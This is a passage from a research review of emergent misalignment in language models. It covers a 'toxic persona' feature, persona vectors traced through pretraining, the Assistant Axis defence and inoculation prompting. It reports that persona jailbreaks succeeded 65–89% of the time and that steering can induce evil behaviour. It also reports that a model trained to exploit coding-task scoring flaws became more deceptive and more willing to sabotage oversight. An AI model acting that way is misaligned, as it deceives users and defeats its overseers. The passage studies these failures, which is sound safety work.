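The feature with the strongest effect responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining documents and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. An increase in the feature's activity distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main set of models.

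Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one that responded to long passages of deliberately terrible advice, which makes sense because someone who gives bad advice may be joking. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. The toxic persona feature, by contrast, led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. So "misalignment" in these experiments covers several characters, and no single direction accounts for all of it.

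These results fit the inheritance reading well. During pretraining, the model learns to predict villains and satirists. Fine-tuning on bad advice then amplifies these characters because they make the training answers more likely, and their other habits are amplified too. Marks and colleagues describe a related case that doesn't involve villains. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. Bird names have no direct connection to the number of states, but a writer of that period would have used the old names and given that number.

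Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice lowered it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours remained above their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mostly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour and does less to undo the original fine-tuning. If fine-tuning leaves the underlying capacity intact, that would explain why so few examples can make a model misaligned or reverse the misalignment.

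The toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became more active at 5% bad examples, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

### Where the features come from

A feature that responds to villains in old documents may have formed during pretraining, but Wang and colleagues found it by starting from models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then tests whether they matter for misalignment, with random directions as a control. The directions are therefore much less likely to merely describe changes caused by the harmful fine-tuning. However, if they are extracted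 from a finished assistant, they could still come from its earlier post-training rather than from pretraining.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment in the training text. In four open-weight models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal rates of such answers. The team then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

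The search shows what the features respond to, but not what training data created them. A feature for villainy would respond to stories about villains even if the model had learned it mostly from abusive forum posts. To establish the cause, someone would have to remove those stories from the corpus, pretrain another model and repeat the harmful fine-tuning.

Another possible explanation for emergent misalignment is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent, rather than moving the Assistant towards villains. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) calls this persona-model collapse. Both effects could occur at once. The paper proposes separating them by training a model on harmful examples while also training it to preserve the base model's answers to questionnaires in different personas. If the Assistant still became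 harmful, collapse wouldn't be necessary for emergent misalignment.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To compute one, a researcher prompts the model to display the trait and then its opposite, and takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

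According to Marks and colleagues, training data, instructions and examples in a prompt can all move a model along the same vectors. This supports the idea that fine-tuning works somewhat like a permanent prompt. The vector for evil also breaks down into autoencoder features for topics such as insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. These features are active on pretraining text about those topics.

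Chen and colleagues' method needs a model that follows instructions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted it to base models. They described a character called Alex, who might intend to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet. They computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, using only coherent answers that displayed the trait.

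Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method can't work until the model writes coherent text. The effect of the evil vector had levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. These checkpoints come long before midtraining, so instruction data added during midtraining can't have created the evil vector.

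Adding a vector from an early checkpoint also made the finished assistant display the trait. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. Pretraining had refined the direction considerably without replacing it. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus 8B.

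Post-training reduced the effect of some vectors. Instruction tuning made it harder to steer the model towards rudeness, but evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out only after DPO. Later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that DPO made toxic output rarer in GPT-2 but left the toxic components usable.

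This is good evidence that a harmful capacity survives post-training. It is weaker evidence about the one-axis reading, because the main experiments measured how much steering increased each trait and did not test whether subtracting the evil vector makes a model considerate.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* addresses normative behaviour more directly, because it looks for the activation direction of the well-behaved character itself. Three open-weight models answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and demon, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. They defined the axis as the Assistant's average activation in its default character minus the mean across the roles. This axis was close to the direction along which the roles differed most, and the Assistant sat near one end of it.

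Besides steering base models with the axis, the team ran the same role-played answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The roles differed along nearly the same main dimensions as in the post-trained version, so the model could evidently distinguish them before post-training. But the post-trained model had written the answers, so some of the similarity could come from obvious differences in the text. The helpful characters that steering brought out in base models were people, such as therapists and consultants, and the association with being an AI seems to come later, with post-training.

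Models don't reliably stay in the Assistant persona. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without a persona drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Models also drifted away from the Assistant persona during conversations about their own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users, even when nobody was trying to manipulate them. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B failed to recognise that a distressed user was in danger and encouraged them to withdraw from the world.

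To limit this drift, the researchers set a minimum τ for the projection onto the axis and corrected any activation that fell below it:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, τ is 3 and the projection is 1, the method adds 2v to bring the projection up to 3. If the projection is already 5, nothing changes. Applying the method to several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In the conversation with the distressed user, Llama instead suggested seeking contact with other people. The team chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The jailbreaks had worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed.

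A direction with roots in pretraining can make an assistant behave better. The direction reflects how closely a model resembles the Assistant, not how good or evil its character is. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, even though models playing demons give more harmful answers. Moving towards the Assistant makes a model safer because developers have trained that character to behave well. If the model moves away, its behaviour depends on which character takes the Assistant's place.

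### Inoculation prompting

If fine-tuning changes what a model predicts about the Assistant, developers should be able to change what the model learns from the training examples without changing the behaviour in them. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

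Bayes' rule shows why this might work. Suppose the prior odds that an assistant is malicious are 1 to 99. A malicious assistant puts a security hole in a program with probability 0.5, and a decent one does so by mistake with probability 0.05. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so two of them raise the probability of malice from 1% to about 50%. But if the user has asked for insecure code to use in a security class, both assistants write it with probability 0.9. Because the two are equally likely to write it, the probability of malice stays at 1% however many of these examples the training includes.

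*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) takes the approach of Betley and colleagues' control experiment further by instructing the model "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training it on insecure code. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad code, the training does less to change how the model behaves when the instruction is absent. Afterwards, the model showed no emergent misalignment under an ordinary prompt.

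The model had still learned the bad behaviour. Telling it "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. An ordinary assistant might also play along with that instruction, so it is more revealing that "You write insecure code" had some of the same effect. So did "You write secure code", which is hard to attribute to malice. The model may have partly learned to associate any mention of writing code with the training examples, which the persona account doesn't predict. Inoculation reduces the model's propensity to misbehave under ordinary prompts, but the capacity remains and other prompts can elicit it.

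### What post-training adds

Most of these methods are better at finding what a model inherited from pretraining than what it learned later. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data because they expected the important representations to form there, so it may have no feature for something that appears only in chats. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took vectors from base checkpoints and tested them in the assistant, so they could find only inherited directions. Vetter and colleagues matched features to web documents, which can't show that a feature came from post-training. This adds to Marks and colleagues' concern that inherited representations may also be easier to interpret. A fairer test would remove all identifiable inherited directions and measure how much of the assistant's good or bad behaviour is left.

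Post-training does more than select a character for the Assistant's turns. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the heading of a document about making anthrax, without any chat formatting, it always changed the subject, even though nothing in the prompt called for the Assistant. The Assistant's refusal might have spread to other characters, or post-training might have built a filter that works whichever character is speaking.

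It is less clear whether post-training can also add new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models have difficulty learning ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire the skill from scratch. If a model can learn chess this way, it could perhaps also learn a way of deceiving people that no character in its pretraining data used.

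This becomes more likely as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would do it. Current evidence is thin. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed little, but they examined it as a late stage in training a 7-billion-parameter model. The models in *The Assistant Axis* either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after brief, narrow training, and they warn that longer training might require different tools.

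In a preliminary experiment closer to the problem developers face, they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks by exploiting flaws in how the tasks were scored. The model scored 0% on the main test for emergent misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active. An inherited character may therefore have contributed to the change, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the deception would remain without it.
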